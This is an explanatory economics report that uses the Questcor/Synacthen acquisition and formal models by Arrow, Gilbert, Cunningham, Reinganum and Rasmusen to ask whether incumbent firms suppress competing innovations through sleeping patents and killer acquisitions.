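# Does the profit motive lead large firms to suppress competing innovations?

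## What counts as suppressing an innovation

A firm suppresses an innovation when it keeps an invention from people who would have used it, in order to protect something it already sells. It can do this by dropping its own research, by holding a patent without using or licensing it, or by buying the invention from someone who planned to use it. Large firms attract most of the suspicion because they have the most profit to lose and the money to buy inventions that threaten it. The economist Fritz Machlup noted in *An Economic Review of the Patent System* (1958) that South Carolina's patent act of 1784 already provided for compulsory licences (a duty to let others use an invention for reasonable payment) where an owner suppressed an invention. Economists still disagree about how often suppression happens, partly because a suppressed invention and a failed one look much the same from outside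 the firm.

### Questcor and Synacthen

Questcor was a Californian company that sold a single drug, Acthar. Acthar is an injectable gel containing ACTH, a hormone that comes from the pituitary glands of pigs. Doctors give it to babies with infantile spasms, a rare and very serious seizure disorder, and to some adults with kidney disease or multiple sclerosis. Questcor bought Acthar in 2001 for $100,000 plus royalties, when a vial cost $40. On a single day in August 2007 it raised the price from $1,650 to $23,269, and by January 2017 a vial cost $34,034. These figures come from the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2017), which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an agency that enforces competition law, filed with five states. Nobody else sold ACTH as a treatment in the United States, and Acthar's net sales passed $1 billion in 2015.

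Doctors abroad treated the same conditions with Synacthen Depot, a synthetic version of the hormone. The Swiss company Novartis sold it, but it was not approved in the US. In late 2011 Novartis decided to sell the US rights, and dozens of companies contacted it. Three made formal offers and negotiated near-final contracts. According to the FTC, each of the three planned to develop Synacthen for infantile spasms, a kidney disease or both, and to price it well below Acthar.

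Questcor asked Novartis about Synacthen in 2009 without success, and didn't pursue it further while it believed that no other firm wanted to bring the drug to America. In October 2012 it learned that another firm did, contacted Novartis immediately, and won the rights in June 2013. Questcor (2013) announced that it had paid $60 million up front and would pay at least $75 million more in later years; the FTC expected the total to reach $300 million. One losing bidder, Retrophin, had offered $16 million, according to the law firm McDermott. The gap was probably smaller than it looks, since the losing bids also promised later payments and a share of sales, but Questcor guaranteed far more money than any other bidder.

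When Questcor announced the purchase, it said it would seek US approval for Synacthen, both for conditions that Acthar did not treat and for conditions where Synacthen might work better. The FTC alleged that the purchase was purely defensive. The agency said Questcor had done little due diligence and had only "inchoate plans" for the drug, and that a few months earlier Questcor's senior people had questioned whether Synacthen was worth anything to the company.

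Another drug maker, Mallinckrodt, bought Questcor in August 2014 for about $5.9 billion. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Drug Pricing Investigation* (2020), which drew on internal papers from that deal, quotes Mallinckrodt's deal team as saying that Questcor had "walled off" possible competition. The committee's staff found that executives counted the Synacthen purchase as one of the ways Questcor had done this. The deal team was describing Questcor from the buyer's side, a year after the Synacthen purchase, so its words are stronger evidence of what the purchase was worth to Acthar's owner than of what Questcor intended.

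Questcor steered Synacthen's development toward uses that would not conflict with Acthar, as Fierce Pharma reported in *Mallinckrodt's Acthar drama continues with $100M FTC settlement*. Development continued under Mallinckrodt, where the drug was renamed MNK-1411 and entered trials for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease of childhood.

The FTC opened its investigation in 2014 and filed its complaint and a settlement together in January 2017. Mallinckrodt agreed to pay $100 million, about five weeks of Acthar's 2015 sales, and to license Synacthen to another company for infantile spasms and nephrotic syndrome, a kidney disorder. No court ruled on the allegations. Mallinckrodt admitted nothing, and a spokesperson told American Pharmaceutical Review, in *Mallinckrodt and FTC Resolve Questcor Matter*, that the company continued to "strongly disagree" with them.

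Economists would call Questcor an *incumbent*, a firm already earning profit from a product that a new invention could displace. An *entrant* is a firm, usually new or small, that would compete with the incumbent if its invention reached the market. Each of the losing bidders hoped to become one. *Overlap* is how much an acquired project would compete with what the buyer already sells or develops. Here the overlap was nearly as large as possible, because both drugs deliver the same hormone activity to the same patients. *Shelving* means ending a project, or leaving it unused, when it could have continued.

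A *killer acquisition* is the purchase of a firm to end its project and so prevent future competition. The term comes from *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021), a statistical study of drug projects that changed hands, which opens with the example of Questcor. The example does not quite fit the definition, because Questcor bought the rights to a drug, not the firm that owned it. *Killer Acquisitions* also states that Questcor did not develop Synacthen. This is accurate for the uses where the drug would have competed with Acthar, but it omits the later work on muscular dystrophy.

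### The right to leave an invention unused

Questcor's contract with Novartis contained terms meant to make Questcor pursue US approval. If Questcor had owned a patent and had no such contract, American law would not have required it to seek approval. A patent owner can call on the state, for a fixed number of years, to stop anyone else from using the invention commercially, but has no general duty to use it.

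In *Continental Paper Bag Co. v. Eastern Paper Bag Co.* (1908), the Supreme Court held that a patent owner's right to exclude others does not depend on using the invention. Eastern had sued Continental for infringing its patent on an improved machine for making paper bags, which Eastern itself did not use. The Court decided that a court will not refuse an injunction (an order to stop infringing) merely because the owner has left the invention idle, but it left open an exception for cases "where the public interest is involved". A patent whose owner neither uses the invention nor licenses it is called a *sleeping patent*, and owning one is not in itself illegal.

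In the 1870s, when free traders in Europe were close to abolishing patents, defenders of the patent system accepted compulsory licensing as a compromise to keep the system. Machlup observed in 1958 that the United States was still resisting the idea.

The legal limits on suppression come mostly from competition law, and competition authorities can't stop a deal they don't know about. A *notification threshold* is the deal size above which firms must report a merger to the authorities before it closes. A smaller purchase can still be illegal, but the firms don't have to report it, and the authority may find out only after the buyer owns the project. The FTC began investigating the Synacthen purchase after it had closed, and McDermott thinks a lawsuit by Retrophin, the losing bidder, probably prompted the investigation. Under the settlement, Mallinckrodt must now give the FTC advance notice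 of any further purchase of American rights to ACTH drugs.

### Would another owner have taken it further?

An owner has suppressed a project, at least in part, if the project would have gone further under a different owner. This test is more useful than asking whether the owner had a defensive motive, because motives are hard to prove and a defensive motive does no harm if no other owner would have done better.

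The FTC's case rested on this comparison. It claimed that if Questcor had not bought Synacthen, one of the three other bidders would have acquired it and developed it to compete with Acthar at a lower price. There is decent evidence for this, since all three had the money, the expertise and plans for winning approval, and had reached the stage of exchanging contract terms.

There is also a fair amount of evidence against calling this case suppression. The FTC conceded "significant uncertainty" over whether regulators would ever approve Synacthen. In its reply to the settlement, Mallinckrodt pointed to another listed company that had developed its own synthetic ACTH in 2013 and announced plans to enter the American market for the same two conditions. By 2016 that company was looking for a larger partner because of the time and money involved. Mallinckrodt added that Synacthen Depot contains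 benzyl alcohol, which can be toxic to infants, although doctors outside the United States had been treating infantile spasms with the drug for decades.

The settlement then supplied a different owner, which is rare. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Equitable Monetary Relief* required Mallinckrodt to grant an exclusive, perpetual, royalty-free licence for the two competing uses, with no minimum price. Mallinckrodt itself had to keep making the payments due to Novartis. In July 2017 the FTC approved a small company, West Therapeutic Development, as the licensee.

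West did not bring a cheap rival to Acthar to market. With a partner, it applied for approval of a long-acting synthetic ACTH, but to diagnose adrenal problems, not to treat spasms. The partner, Assertio Therapeutics (2019), reported that regulators rejected the application in October 2019, mainly because the drug had not shown certain required effects in the body. Drugs.com's *Cosyntropin Depot FDA Approval Status* lists the product as not approved, and its timeline ends with that rejection. The University of Colorado sponsored a late-stage trial of a synthetic ACTH injection for infantile spasms, which trials.co's *A Novel Approach to Infantile Spasms* lists as suspended.

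This weakens the FTC's claim but does not refute it. West started four years later than the 2013 bidders would have, and its product was an alcohol-free formulation that may not be equivalent to Synacthen Depot. The test also requires only that a project would have gone further, not that it would have succeeded. A drug that fails in a proper trial for infantile spasms has still gone further than one that never gets a trial. Most likely, Questcor bought out a real chance of cheaper competition, but a smaller one than the FTC suggested in its complaint.

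The purchase did not keep competitors out of the market permanently. In January 2022, ANI Pharmaceuticals (2022) began selling a different ACTH drug, Cortrophin Gel, in the United States for conditions including multiple sclerosis and rheumatoid arthritis. Acthar still sells despite this competition, and its current owner, Keenova Therapeutics (2026), reported Acthar sales of $205 million for the second quarter of 2026.

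### What only looks like suppression

The different-owner test is most useful for clearing away cases that resemble suppression and are something else.

The most common case mistaken for suppression is a project that failed on its merits. Most experimental drugs and most start-ups fail, so a project's end after a purchase is weak evidence of suppression by itself. Mallinckrodt, for example, ended its muscular dystrophy trial in December 2019 and blamed slow recruitment in a statement that the Muscular Dystrophy Association reprinted as *Mallinckrodt Pharmaceuticals Releases Statement to DMD Community Announcing Discontinuation of Clinical Trials* (2019). The trial had enrolled 44 of a planned 132 patients after 17 months. At that pace it needed nearly three more years to enroll the rest, while competing trials recruited from the same small group of children. This is the company's own account,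 and a company that had suppressed a drug would also offer an innocent explanation. But the numbers are specific, and another owner probably would not have found patients much faster.

Slow adoption is harder to distinguish from suppression. Novartis sold Synacthen abroad for years without getting it approved in the United States. It had no American ACTH business, so it can hardly have delayed to protect one; the market was small and approval was expensive. A manufacturer may likewise wait for its working machines to wear out before installing better ones. Such a delay becomes suppression when the firm also holds a right that keeps others from using the innovation, and one of them would have used it sooner. An unused patent is therefore more suspect than an unused idea that anyone is free to copy.

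Sometimes a product disappears because the buyer has absorbed it. Suppose a large software company buys a small photo-editing app, closes it, and builds its best tool into a program that far more people use. The app's customers have lost a product and the market has lost a competitor, which may be reason enough for a regulator to object. But the invention now reaches more people than it would have alone. Anyone counting suppressed innovations therefore has to look for the technology as well as the brand name. This is easier with drugs than with software, because a molecule can still be identified after another company buys it.

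Concealing damaging findings is different from suppressing an innovation. A company that hides evidence that its own product injures people is concealing a fact about something already on sale. There may be no new invention involved, in which case it makes no sense to ask how far a project would have gone under another owner. Such concealment can do more harm than shelving a patent, but it falls outside this report's question.

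Economists disagree about how many cases remain once these are excluded, and about whether profit encourages large firms to suppress innovations. Some argue that it does, because a new product reduces what the incumbent already earns. Others argue that profit encourages firms to use inventions, because an idle invention earns nothing and a rival may bring out something similar. A third view is that large firms seldom stop research outright and mostly redirect it toward work that suits their existing business.

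## The case that profit favours suppression

The case for expecting suppression combines two claims that economists developed twenty years apart. The first is that an incumbent gains less than an entrant would from using a new invention. The second is that the incumbent will still pay more than the entrant to control it. A firm in that position can sometimes make the most money by buying an invention and leaving it unused, so it could suppress the invention purely for profit, without spite or bad judgment.

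### What a monopolist gains from an invention

In 1962, the American economist Kenneth Arrow made the claim about use. He took an invention that makes an existing product cheaper to produce and compared its value in two industries. In one, a monopolist makes the product and nobody else can enter or invent. In the other, many firms make the product, competition keeps the price at cost, and an inventor with a perfect patent charges them all a royalty.

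Suppose a product costs 60 to make, and buyers take 40 units at a price of 60 and one unit fewer for each price increase of 1. A monopolist does best by charging 80, which sells 20 units and earns 400. In a competitive industry, the price is 60 and nobody earns a profit. An invention then cuts the cost to 40. The monopolist's best price falls to 70, where it sells 30 units and earns 900, so the invention adds 500 to its profit. In the competitive industry, the inventor can charge a royalty of 20 on each of 40 units and collect 800. That is less than the monopolist's 900, but all of it is new profit, so the inventor gains 300 more from the invention than the monopolist does.

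A bigger invention might cut the cost to 10. The most profitable price for its owner is then 55, which is less than the old method costs, so the old method no longer limits what the owner can charge. Arrow called such an invention drastic. Either the inventor or the monopolist would earn 2,025 from owning it. The inventor gains all of this, but the monopolist gains only 1,625, because the other 400 replaces profit it was already earning. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, traces the name for this, the *replacement effect*, to the economist Jean Tirole.

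The replacement effect explains neglect better than suppression. If the smaller invention cost 600 to develop, the inventor would develop it but the monopolist would not. But Arrow assumed that nobody could enter the monopolist's market, so his monopolist isn't keeping the invention from a rival who would have used it.

### Why the incumbent outbids the entrant

In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped the assumption that a monopolist can count on keeping its old profit if it does nothing. In their model, an entrant competes with the monopolist for the patent on a new technology, and whichever firm spends more on research wins it.

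Gilbert's *Patents, Sleeping Patents, and Entry Deterrence* gives an example in which a monopolist can outspend an entrant for a patent. The monopolist earns 100 a year from its product. If an entrant patents a substitute, the two firms earn 70 each. If the monopolist patents it, the monopolist earns 150 from both products. Arrow's comparison measures each firm's gain over its current profit, so the substitute is worth 50 to the monopolist and 70 to the entrant. But the monopolist's profit falls to 70 if it loses the patent, so it can afford to spend the equivalent of 80 a year to win, while the entrant can afford no more than 70.

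In general, let M be what the incumbent earns with both products, D what it earns from the old product after entry, and E what the entrant earns. The incumbent will outbid the entrant when

M − D > E, or equivalently M > D + E.

So the incumbent wins whenever one owner of both products would earn more than two competitors would earn between them. This is usually the case, because a single owner could run the two products just as the rivals would have, and can generally earn more by not undercutting itself. Economists call the extra profit the *efficiency effect*, though it comes from charging customers higher prices.

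The condition fails for a drastic invention. In the cost-cutting example, an entrant that wins the bigger invention takes the whole market and earns 2,025, the same as the monopolist would earn with it, so neither can outbid the other. With the smaller invention, the entrant would earn 800 by pricing just under 60, leaving the incumbent with nothing. The incumbent would earn 900 by winning, so it can bid up to 900, compared with the 500 the invention was worth to it when it faced no rival.

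Economists call this *pre-emption*, which means securing a patent, project or team first so that a rival cannot use it. The incumbent can gain from this even if it is less efficient at research than the entrant. In Gilbert's example, it gains from a research programme that costs it 79, although the entrant could do the same work for 70. Gilbert called this "the worst of all worlds", because the incumbent spends nearly all of its extra monopoly profit on wasteful research whose main effect is to keep a competitor out.

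Questcor behaved like Arrow's secure monopolist until it learned of another bidder for Synacthen, and like Gilbert and Newbery's threatened monopolist afterwards. The timing suggests that the drug was worth more to Questcor when someone else wanted it, though it doesn't prove what Questcor intended to do with the drug.

### When a patent sleeps

A monopolist that patents a new product before a rival can does not always suppress it. The monopolist that earns 150 from two products, for example, sells both. A monopolist would leave the patent unused only if the patent's sole value was in keeping the product from a rival.

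In Gilbert's example, a new product costs the same to make as the old one and appeals to the same buyers, but the patented design is expensive to develop for sale. The monopolist earns 100 with or without the new product. If an entrant gets the patent, each firm earns 40. The entrant will therefore spend up to 40 to win the patent, and the incumbent needs to spend only slightly more to avoid losing 60 of profit. Once the incumbent has the patent, it has no reason to pay for development, so it leaves the patent unused.

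The motive is even stronger when the new technology is worse than the old one. Entry then lowers the industry's total profit both by adding competition and by bringing in a less efficient producer. Under this theory, the invention most likely to be suppressed is therefore a mediocre substitute. The public loses mainly the lower price that competition would have brought, and may not lose a better product.

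A monopolist with no fear of entry would not deliberately create a sleeping patent, because it would save money by postponing the research until it wanted to use the result. Stiglitz, Dasgupta and Gilbert likewise found, in a model of invention over time, that a pure monopolist invents when it is ready to use the invention, whereas firms competing for patents may invent well before anyone uses the result. Sleeping patents therefore suggest that an incumbent expects a challenge.

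Gilbert thought deliberate sleeping patents were very rare. Most products can be designed in many ways, and an incumbent that patents one design leaves the others open. He wrote that using patents to fence in such a market is "about as effective as holding back a flood with a sieve". In a later survey, he listed three requirements for pre-emption: the highest spender must be nearly sure to win, the patent must block every other way into the market, and the incumbent must face no competition in the old technology. Few markets meet all three conditions.

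Pre-emption also depends on how the research race works. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a firm with a tiny head start can drive its rivals out of a race if they have no way of overtaking it. If a follower can jump ahead, for instance by finishing an early stage first, it may stay in and compete hard. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the incumbent may invest less than the entrant when research spending buys only a chance of success. Salant (1982) objected in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that their model tacitly assumes that owners can't sell patents.

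### Buying a project to end it

If owners can sell their projects, an incumbent can wait until someone else has a promising one and buy it, instead of having to win a research race. Cunningham and colleagues model such a purchase in three steps. First, the incumbent decides whether to buy an entrant's unfinished project. Then whoever owns the project decides whether to pay to finish it. Finally, the firms sell whatever products they have.

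Suppose the incumbent earns 100 while it is alone in the market. If the entrant launches its product, each firm earns 40. If the incumbent owned both products, it would earn only 110, because the new product would mostly take customers from the old one. Finishing the new product costs 15, and we assume for now that the project is certain to succeed.

The entrant would finish the project, because it would spend 15 to earn 40, a gain of 25. The incumbent would not, because it would spend 15 to raise its profit by only 10, a disincentive known as the replacement effect. But entry would cost the incumbent 60, so it would pay up to 60 to prevent it. The entrant would accept anything above 25, so the two can easily agree on a price.

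| What happens to the project | Incumbent earns | Entrant earns | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entrant finishes it and competes | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| The incumbent buys it and finishes it | 95 | 0 | 95 |
| The incumbent buys it and ends it | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The table leaves out the purchase price because it only moves money from one firm to the other. At a price of 40, for example, the incumbent keeps 60 instead of the 40 it would earn by competing, and the entrant gets 40 instead of 25. Both firms gain, but the customers, who would have had a second product and lower prices, have no part in the negotiation.

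Cunningham and colleagues state the rule for any project. Let p be the chance of success, k the remaining cost, and L whatever the owner could recover by abandoning the project. The owner finishes it if

p × (profit the new product adds) − k ≥ L.

In the example the new product adds 40 for the entrant and 10 for the incumbent. With certain success and nothing to recover, the entrant will finish any project that costs up to 40, and the incumbent any that costs up to 10. When the cost lies between 10 and 40, the incumbent ends a project that the entrant would have finished. Buying it for that purpose pays if

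p × (profit the incumbent loses to entry) ≥ p × (entrant's profit) − k − L,

which here means that 60 must be at least 25.

If finishing costs only 5, the incumbent still buys the project but completes it. It pays the entrant 35, spends 5, and keeps 70 out of 110, compared with the 40 it would earn if the entrant competed. Customers get the new product without the competition. Regulators may object to both kinds of purchase, but the incumbent suppresses an invention only when it ends the project.

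An outside bidder with no competing product values the project at 25, as the entrant does, and would finish it. The incumbent can outbid any such bidder and still gain substantially. Questcor's winning bid for Synacthen fits this pattern, but a high bid is weak evidence of suppression, because a firm that expects to develop a drug better than others would will also bid more for it.

### What weakens or reverses the result

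The incumbent in the example ends the project because finishing it costs more than it adds to profit. Once someone has spent the 15, the incumbent earns 110 with the new product and 100 without it, so it will sell the new product. Cunningham and colleagues also conclude that there would be no killer acquisitions if development cost nothing. The incumbent would shelve a finished invention only if switching to it cost at least as much as it added to monopoly profit. In this example, having to buy new machinery for 12 would be enough to prevent the switch. The theory therefore gives more reason to suspect the purchase of a half-developed drug than the purchase of a product already on sale.

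Existing competition weakens the motive because the incumbent has less to protect. Suppose the incumbent already shares the market and earns 30, and that after entry it and the entrant would each earn 25. Blocking entry is then worth only 5 to the incumbent. The project is worth 25 minus 15, or 10, to the entrant, who won't sell for less, so the incumbent would lose money by buying the project to end it. Most of the entrant's customers would come from other firms, so an incumbent that paid to remove the entrant would mostly be protecting those firms' profits.

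How much competition discourages the purchase itself depends on whether firms compete on price or output. In the main version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, firms set prices, and a buyer at least as capable as the entrant always gains by buying a project that would otherwise go ahead. With more competitors, the buyer's decision about finishing the project comes closer to the entrant's, so competition protects the invention mostly after the sale. In another version, firms choose how much to produce, and buying the project can be unprofitable, most likely when there are many incumbents. Gilbert's survey describes a related result by John Vickers on patent bidding, in which several established firms compete on output and an entrant will outbid any of them if the patented invention's cost saving is small enough.

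An incumbent has more reason to suppress a competing drug when its own patent has ten years left than when it has one. Once the patent expires, makers of generic copies take much of the profit, so an incumbent whose patent expires next year has little left to protect and will judge a new drug almost as an entrant would. Even an incumbent with many years left will develop a competing drug it buys if it has a large enough advantage in developing it.

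Suppression is cheaper when the entrant's project might fail. If the project has an even chance of success, the entrant expects 20 from sales and 5 after costs. The incumbent can then pay 5 to avoid an expected loss of 30, where before it paid 25 to avoid losing 60. If the chance of success is below 37.5%, the entrant would drop the project anyway, and the incumbent would have no reason to pay. Uncertainty also makes the harm harder to detect, since at even odds half of the projects that incumbents ended would have failed anyway. The FTC had this difficulty with Synacthen, which regulators might never have approved.

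An incumbent may end a project even if it is better at development than the entrant. Suppose the incumbent would be certain to succeed and the entrant would have an even chance. Finishing would cost either firm 15, but it would bring the incumbent only 10, while the entrant would expect 20. In the general model, the incumbent is more willing than the entrant to develop the product only if its advantage in the chance of success outweighs the replacement effect. Here the new product adds four times as much to the entrant's profit as to the incumbent's, so the incumbent would have to be at least four times as likely to succeed.

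An incumbent may suppress even a superior product. Suppose the new product would earn the entrant 50 and reduce the incumbent's profit to 30, while a monopolist selling both products would earn 114. The incumbent would still gain only 14 from finishing the project, less than the 15 it would cost. Blocking entry is now worth 70, so the incumbent has even more reason to buy the entrant. It would finish the project if selling both products earned it 130, so quality protects an invention only to the extent that a monopolist can make customers pay for it.

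Arrow's proof concerned cheaper ways of making the same product, and Gilbert warns in his survey that it doesn't carry over directly to new products. He cites a model by Shane Greenstein and Garey Ramey in which every buyer prefers the new product, but a monopolist sells both the old and the new at different prices to buyers who will pay different amounts. For some patterns of demand, the monopolist gains more from the new product than an entrant would. *Are start-Up acquisitions by dominant firms driving innovation or killing competition?* (2026) presents another exception, for markets with network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it. In its model, a dominant firm buys a start-up to keep it from entering the market, but then builds the invention into a better product of its own.

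Whether an incumbent uses a technology it has bought may also depend on the threat of further entry. In the model in *Acquisition-Induced Kill Zones* (Teh, Banerjee and Wang, 2026), fear of competition can lead a firm to buy an invention, but the firm may then shelve it because the acquisition has made further entry less likely.

Overlap between the two products strengthens the incentive to suppress only up to a point. If they were so alike that competition left each firm with 12, the entrant would lose 3 by finishing its project and would drop it, so the incumbent could keep its monopoly without paying anyone. The incentive is strongest when the entrant's product is similar enough to take the incumbent's customers but different enough for the entrant to make money.

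Several incumbents may face the same threat. Suppose three firms would each lose 30 to an entrant who will sell for 25. Any of them would gain 5 by buying, but would gain 30 if one of the others bought instead, so each has a reason to wait. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues find that at least one firm is more likely to buy when more incumbents are able to bid. When the bidders differ only in how much their products overlap with the new one, the firm with the closest product buys it, because that firm has the most to lose. A firm with a more distant product can still win if it is much better at development, and in that case it buys the project to finish it.

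### What the theory predicts

Investigators can test the theory without knowing what anyone intended. If it is right, incumbents should buy projects that overlap with their own products more often than projects that don't. After the purchase, they should end the overlapping projects more often. The difference should be greatest where few other products compete and where the patent on the incumbent's own product has many years left. Cunningham and colleagues tested all these predictions on drug projects.

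Buying overlapping projects more often than others would be weak evidence of suppression, since a firm knows most about technology close to its own and may be the best owner for it. But if firms bought for that reason, they should finish overlapping projects at least as often as others. A higher rate of termination is therefore stronger evidence, although a firm with two similar projects may drop one just to avoid paying for both. The predictions about competition and patent life help separate these motives, because a firm that only wants to avoid duplication has no obvious reason to drop more projects when it has few rivals or a long-lived patent.

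## The case that profit favours using new inventions

An incumbent can suppress only an invention that it controls. Economists who doubt that suppression is common mostly accept that an incumbent would like to be rid of a rival's invention, but they question whether it could acquire the invention at a sensible price and whether it would then leave the invention unused.

### Selling the patent

In Gilbert's example, a monopolist spends 79 a year on research that an entrant could have done for 70, to earn 150 from two products instead of 70 from one. Salant argued that this waste occurs only if the entrant can't sell its patent. If it can, the entrant does the research for 70 and offers the patent to the monopolist, which would pay up to 80 to avoid competing with it. If they settle on 75, the entrant makes a profit of 5 and the monopolist keeps 75 of its 150, more than the 71 it would have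 kept by doing the research itself.

The entrant wins this race whatever price the two firms would agree on for the patent. If the entrant comes first, the monopolist has to buy the patent, so the entrant gains exactly what the monopolist loses. Both firms therefore have the same amount at stake, and the one with cheaper research can outspend the other. Salant concluded that pre-emptive patenting never happens when owners can sell their patents. Gilbert seems to have accepted this, since his later survey lists the entrant's inability to make such a deal among the assumptions behind pre-emption.

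This changes who invents, but it doesn't show that anyone uses the invention. In Gilbert's example of a sleeping patent, the new design adds nothing to the monopolist's profit. A monopolist that bought the patent from an entrant would therefore still have no reason to pay for development, and the invention would go unused even though the better inventor had produced it.

Rasmusen (1999), in *Entry*, a chapter of a game theory textbook, gives a condition for use. Let y be what the old patent earns, v what the new one would earn in its place, and Z the cost of bringing the new one to market. A firm that owns both will use the new one if

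v − Z ≥ y.

If the old patent earns 100 and the new one would earn 130, a firm that owns both will switch as long as the launch costs no more than 30, regardless of who invented the new product. Salant saw no more reason to expect the incumbent to buy the entrant's patent than to expect the entrant to buy the incumbent's. But an entrant that buys the old patent then has the same reasons as the incumbent to shelve the new one.

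Rasmusen thinks a sleeping patent, one left unused, can help society by avoiding the cost of launching a product that adds less value than it costs. That is right if value means the owner's revenue, but this measure leaves out what customers gain from a lower price. One of his examples suggests how large that gain can be. In 1976 the Romanoff Caviar Company, an American firm, said it had developed synthetic caviar as a "defensive marketing weapon". The product would sell for a quarter of the existing price, but Romanoff would not launch it in the United States unless the Soviet Union launched one first. Business Week's explanation was that Romanoff didn't want to lose sales of real caviar. Rasmusen warns that everyone in the story had strategic reasons for what they said, so this may not have been a real case of suppression.

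If selling to an incumbent always beats competing with it, start-ups should never enter its market. The model in Gans and Stern's *Incumbency and R&D Incentives* (2000) shares Salant's premise that one firm earns more than two competitors combined. According to *How Entrepreneurs Affect the Rate and Direction of Inventive Activity*, they called entry by a start-up "something of an economic puzzle" unless the two sides have different information that they can't write into a contract.

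Start-ups do enter the market, so many possible sales to incumbents must fall through. An inventor without a solid patent may have to explain the technology to the buyer, who may then refuse to pay. Gans and Stern add that the incumbent can threaten during negotiations to develop an imitation. Gilbert describes a partial defence, from a model by Anton and Yao, in which the inventor threatens to license the know-how to the buyer's competitors. A failed sale often makes suppression less likely because the start-up then has to compete with the incumbent, although it may give up instead.

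### A race nobody is sure to win

Incumbents also lose races because they don't try very hard. In Gilbert and Newbery's race, the firm that spends the most is certain to win. Reinganum (1982), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, which appeared in a journal the following year, assumed instead that spending buys only a better chance. In her model, the probability that a firm has made the discovery by date t is

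1 − e^(−ht),

where h rises with the firm's research spending. A firm with an h of 0.1 a year has roughly a 10% chance in any one year and a 63% chance within ten years.

Suppose the invention is drastic, so that the winner earns 200 and the loser nothing. If nobody makes the discovery, the incumbent keeps earning 100. A new laboratory costs 15 and has a 10% chance of making the discovery first. The laboratory is worth 10% of 200, or 20, to the entrant, so the entrant builds it. An incumbent that feels safe would gain only an extra 100 from the discovery, so the laboratory is worth 10 to it and it doesn't build. If the incumbent thinks the entrant has a 20% chance of success, it expects to earn 80 without the laboratory, which raises the laboratory's value to 12. The incumbent will build only if it puts the entrant's chance above 50%.

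In Gilbert and Newbery's race, an incumbent that holds back is sure to lose the patent, so it compares winning with losing, but in Reinganum's it may well keep its old profit for some time. Any research that speeds up the discovery in Reinganum's model also ends that profit sooner. Rasmusen distinguishes research that hastens a discovery from research that only determines who gets it. In his own patent race, where research only determines who wins, the incumbent spends at least as much as the entrant.

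In 1985 Reinganum extended her model to many challengers and a series of inventions, each of which makes the previous one worthless. In her model, the challengers all invest the same amount and the incumbent invests less, so with nine challengers the incumbent has less than a one-in-ten chance of making the next discovery. She wrote that a firm has temporary monopoly power but "is soon overthrown by a more inventive challenger". She presented this as a formal version of "creative destruction", the economist Joseph Schumpeter's term for the way new products and firms displace old ones.

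There is some evidence that being a challenger strengthens a firm's incentive to innovate and that defending a position weakens it. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites studies by Khanna, by Lerner, and by Czarnitzki and Kraft that found this. Reinganum's model is one possible explanation. In her model, past research gives a firm no advantage, so no firm can build a lead. Gilbert describes another possible explanation, from simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which past research does give an advantage. A follower may still outspend the leader in these simulations, because the leader can rely on what it already knows.

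The economists who expect suppression can reply that Reinganum's result is most secure for drastic inventions, which an incumbent can't profit by buying anyway, and less secure for close substitutes. Suppose an incumbent earns 100 now and would earn 130 with both products, but if an entrant made the new product, the entrant would earn 70 and the incumbent 40. A one-in-ten chance of the discovery is worth 7 to the entrant, 3 to an incumbent that expects no entry, and 9 to an incumbent that is certain the entrant will otherwise succeed. Once the entrant's chance of success passes two-thirds, the incumbent has more reason to invest than the entrant does. Gilbert says it is easy to find plausible examples in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the entrant's rate.

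Reinganum's model also gives an incumbent no way to recover after losing the race, but a real incumbent can try to buy the winner. It could neglect research, as Reinganum would expect, and then buy and shut down any invention that threatened it, as Cunningham and colleagues would expect. Her model is therefore better evidence that start-ups will do much of the inventing than that their inventions will reach customers.

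### Paying off one entrant after another

Buying the winner is less profitable if other entrants will follow. In the earlier example, the incumbent earned 100 alone and 40 after entry, and an entrant would accept no less than 25 for its project. Suppose three such entrants will appear one after another. Buying all three would cost at least 75, leaving the incumbent with at most 25, less than the 40 it would earn by letting the first one in. This assumes that the incumbent keeps its monopoly only if it buys all three, and that no one else would enter a market already shared by two firms.

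An incumbent that foresees all three entrants will not buy the first, but one that doesn't may end up buying all three. Each time a new entrant appears, the earlier payments are already spent, and 25 still looks cheap next to 60.

Incumbents buy rivals to avoid competition, but the prospect of a buyout can also attract an entrant that would otherwise have stayed away, as Rasmusen (1988) showed in *Entry for Buyout*. In the numerical version in his textbook, a monopolist that faces no threat of entry makes a profit of 999. An entrant would have to spend 300 on capacity and would get back only 299 by competing, so it ought to stay out. But the incumbent would do just as badly from competition, and would rather pay 712 to buy the entrant. The entrant makes 412 on the deal, and the incumbent is also left with 412, less than half of its original profit.

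The incumbent could announce in advance that it will never buy an entrant, but the entrant would have no reason to believe it, because once the entrant has built its capacity, refusing to buy would leave the incumbent with a loss of 1. The harder the two firms would compete, the more the incumbent gains from a buyout, so a reputation for toughness can work against it. Rasmusen (2025) reports in *Abstracts of Rasmusen's Published Papers* that some firms did enter markets in order to be bought out in the 1890s.

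In Rasmusen's example, the entrant adds capacity to make the same product and invents nothing. Customers still gain a little, because the incumbent ends up with more capacity and cuts its price from 60 to 55. But the implications for innovation are mixed, because an incumbent known for buying rivals may attract copycats as well as inventors.

Rasmusen also found that having many potential entrants can discourage firms from entering in the hope of a buyout. If a dozen firms could enter, buying one would do the incumbent little good, so it would offer little, and no firm would want to enter first. Firms with a product that would pay for itself, like the three entrants in the earlier example, should still enter.

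This argument is weakest when there are few entrants. A patent or a slow approval process can limit them to one or two. The incumbent in the example could buy out two at 25 each and be left with 50, compared with 40 if it let the first one in.

An incumbent may also only need to delay a rival. ANI Pharmaceuticals did bring a competitor to Acthar to the American market, but more than eight years after Questcor bought Synacthen. In 2015 alone, Acthar's sales were more than three times the total the FTC expected Questcor to pay for Synacthen.

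### Money, factories and distribution

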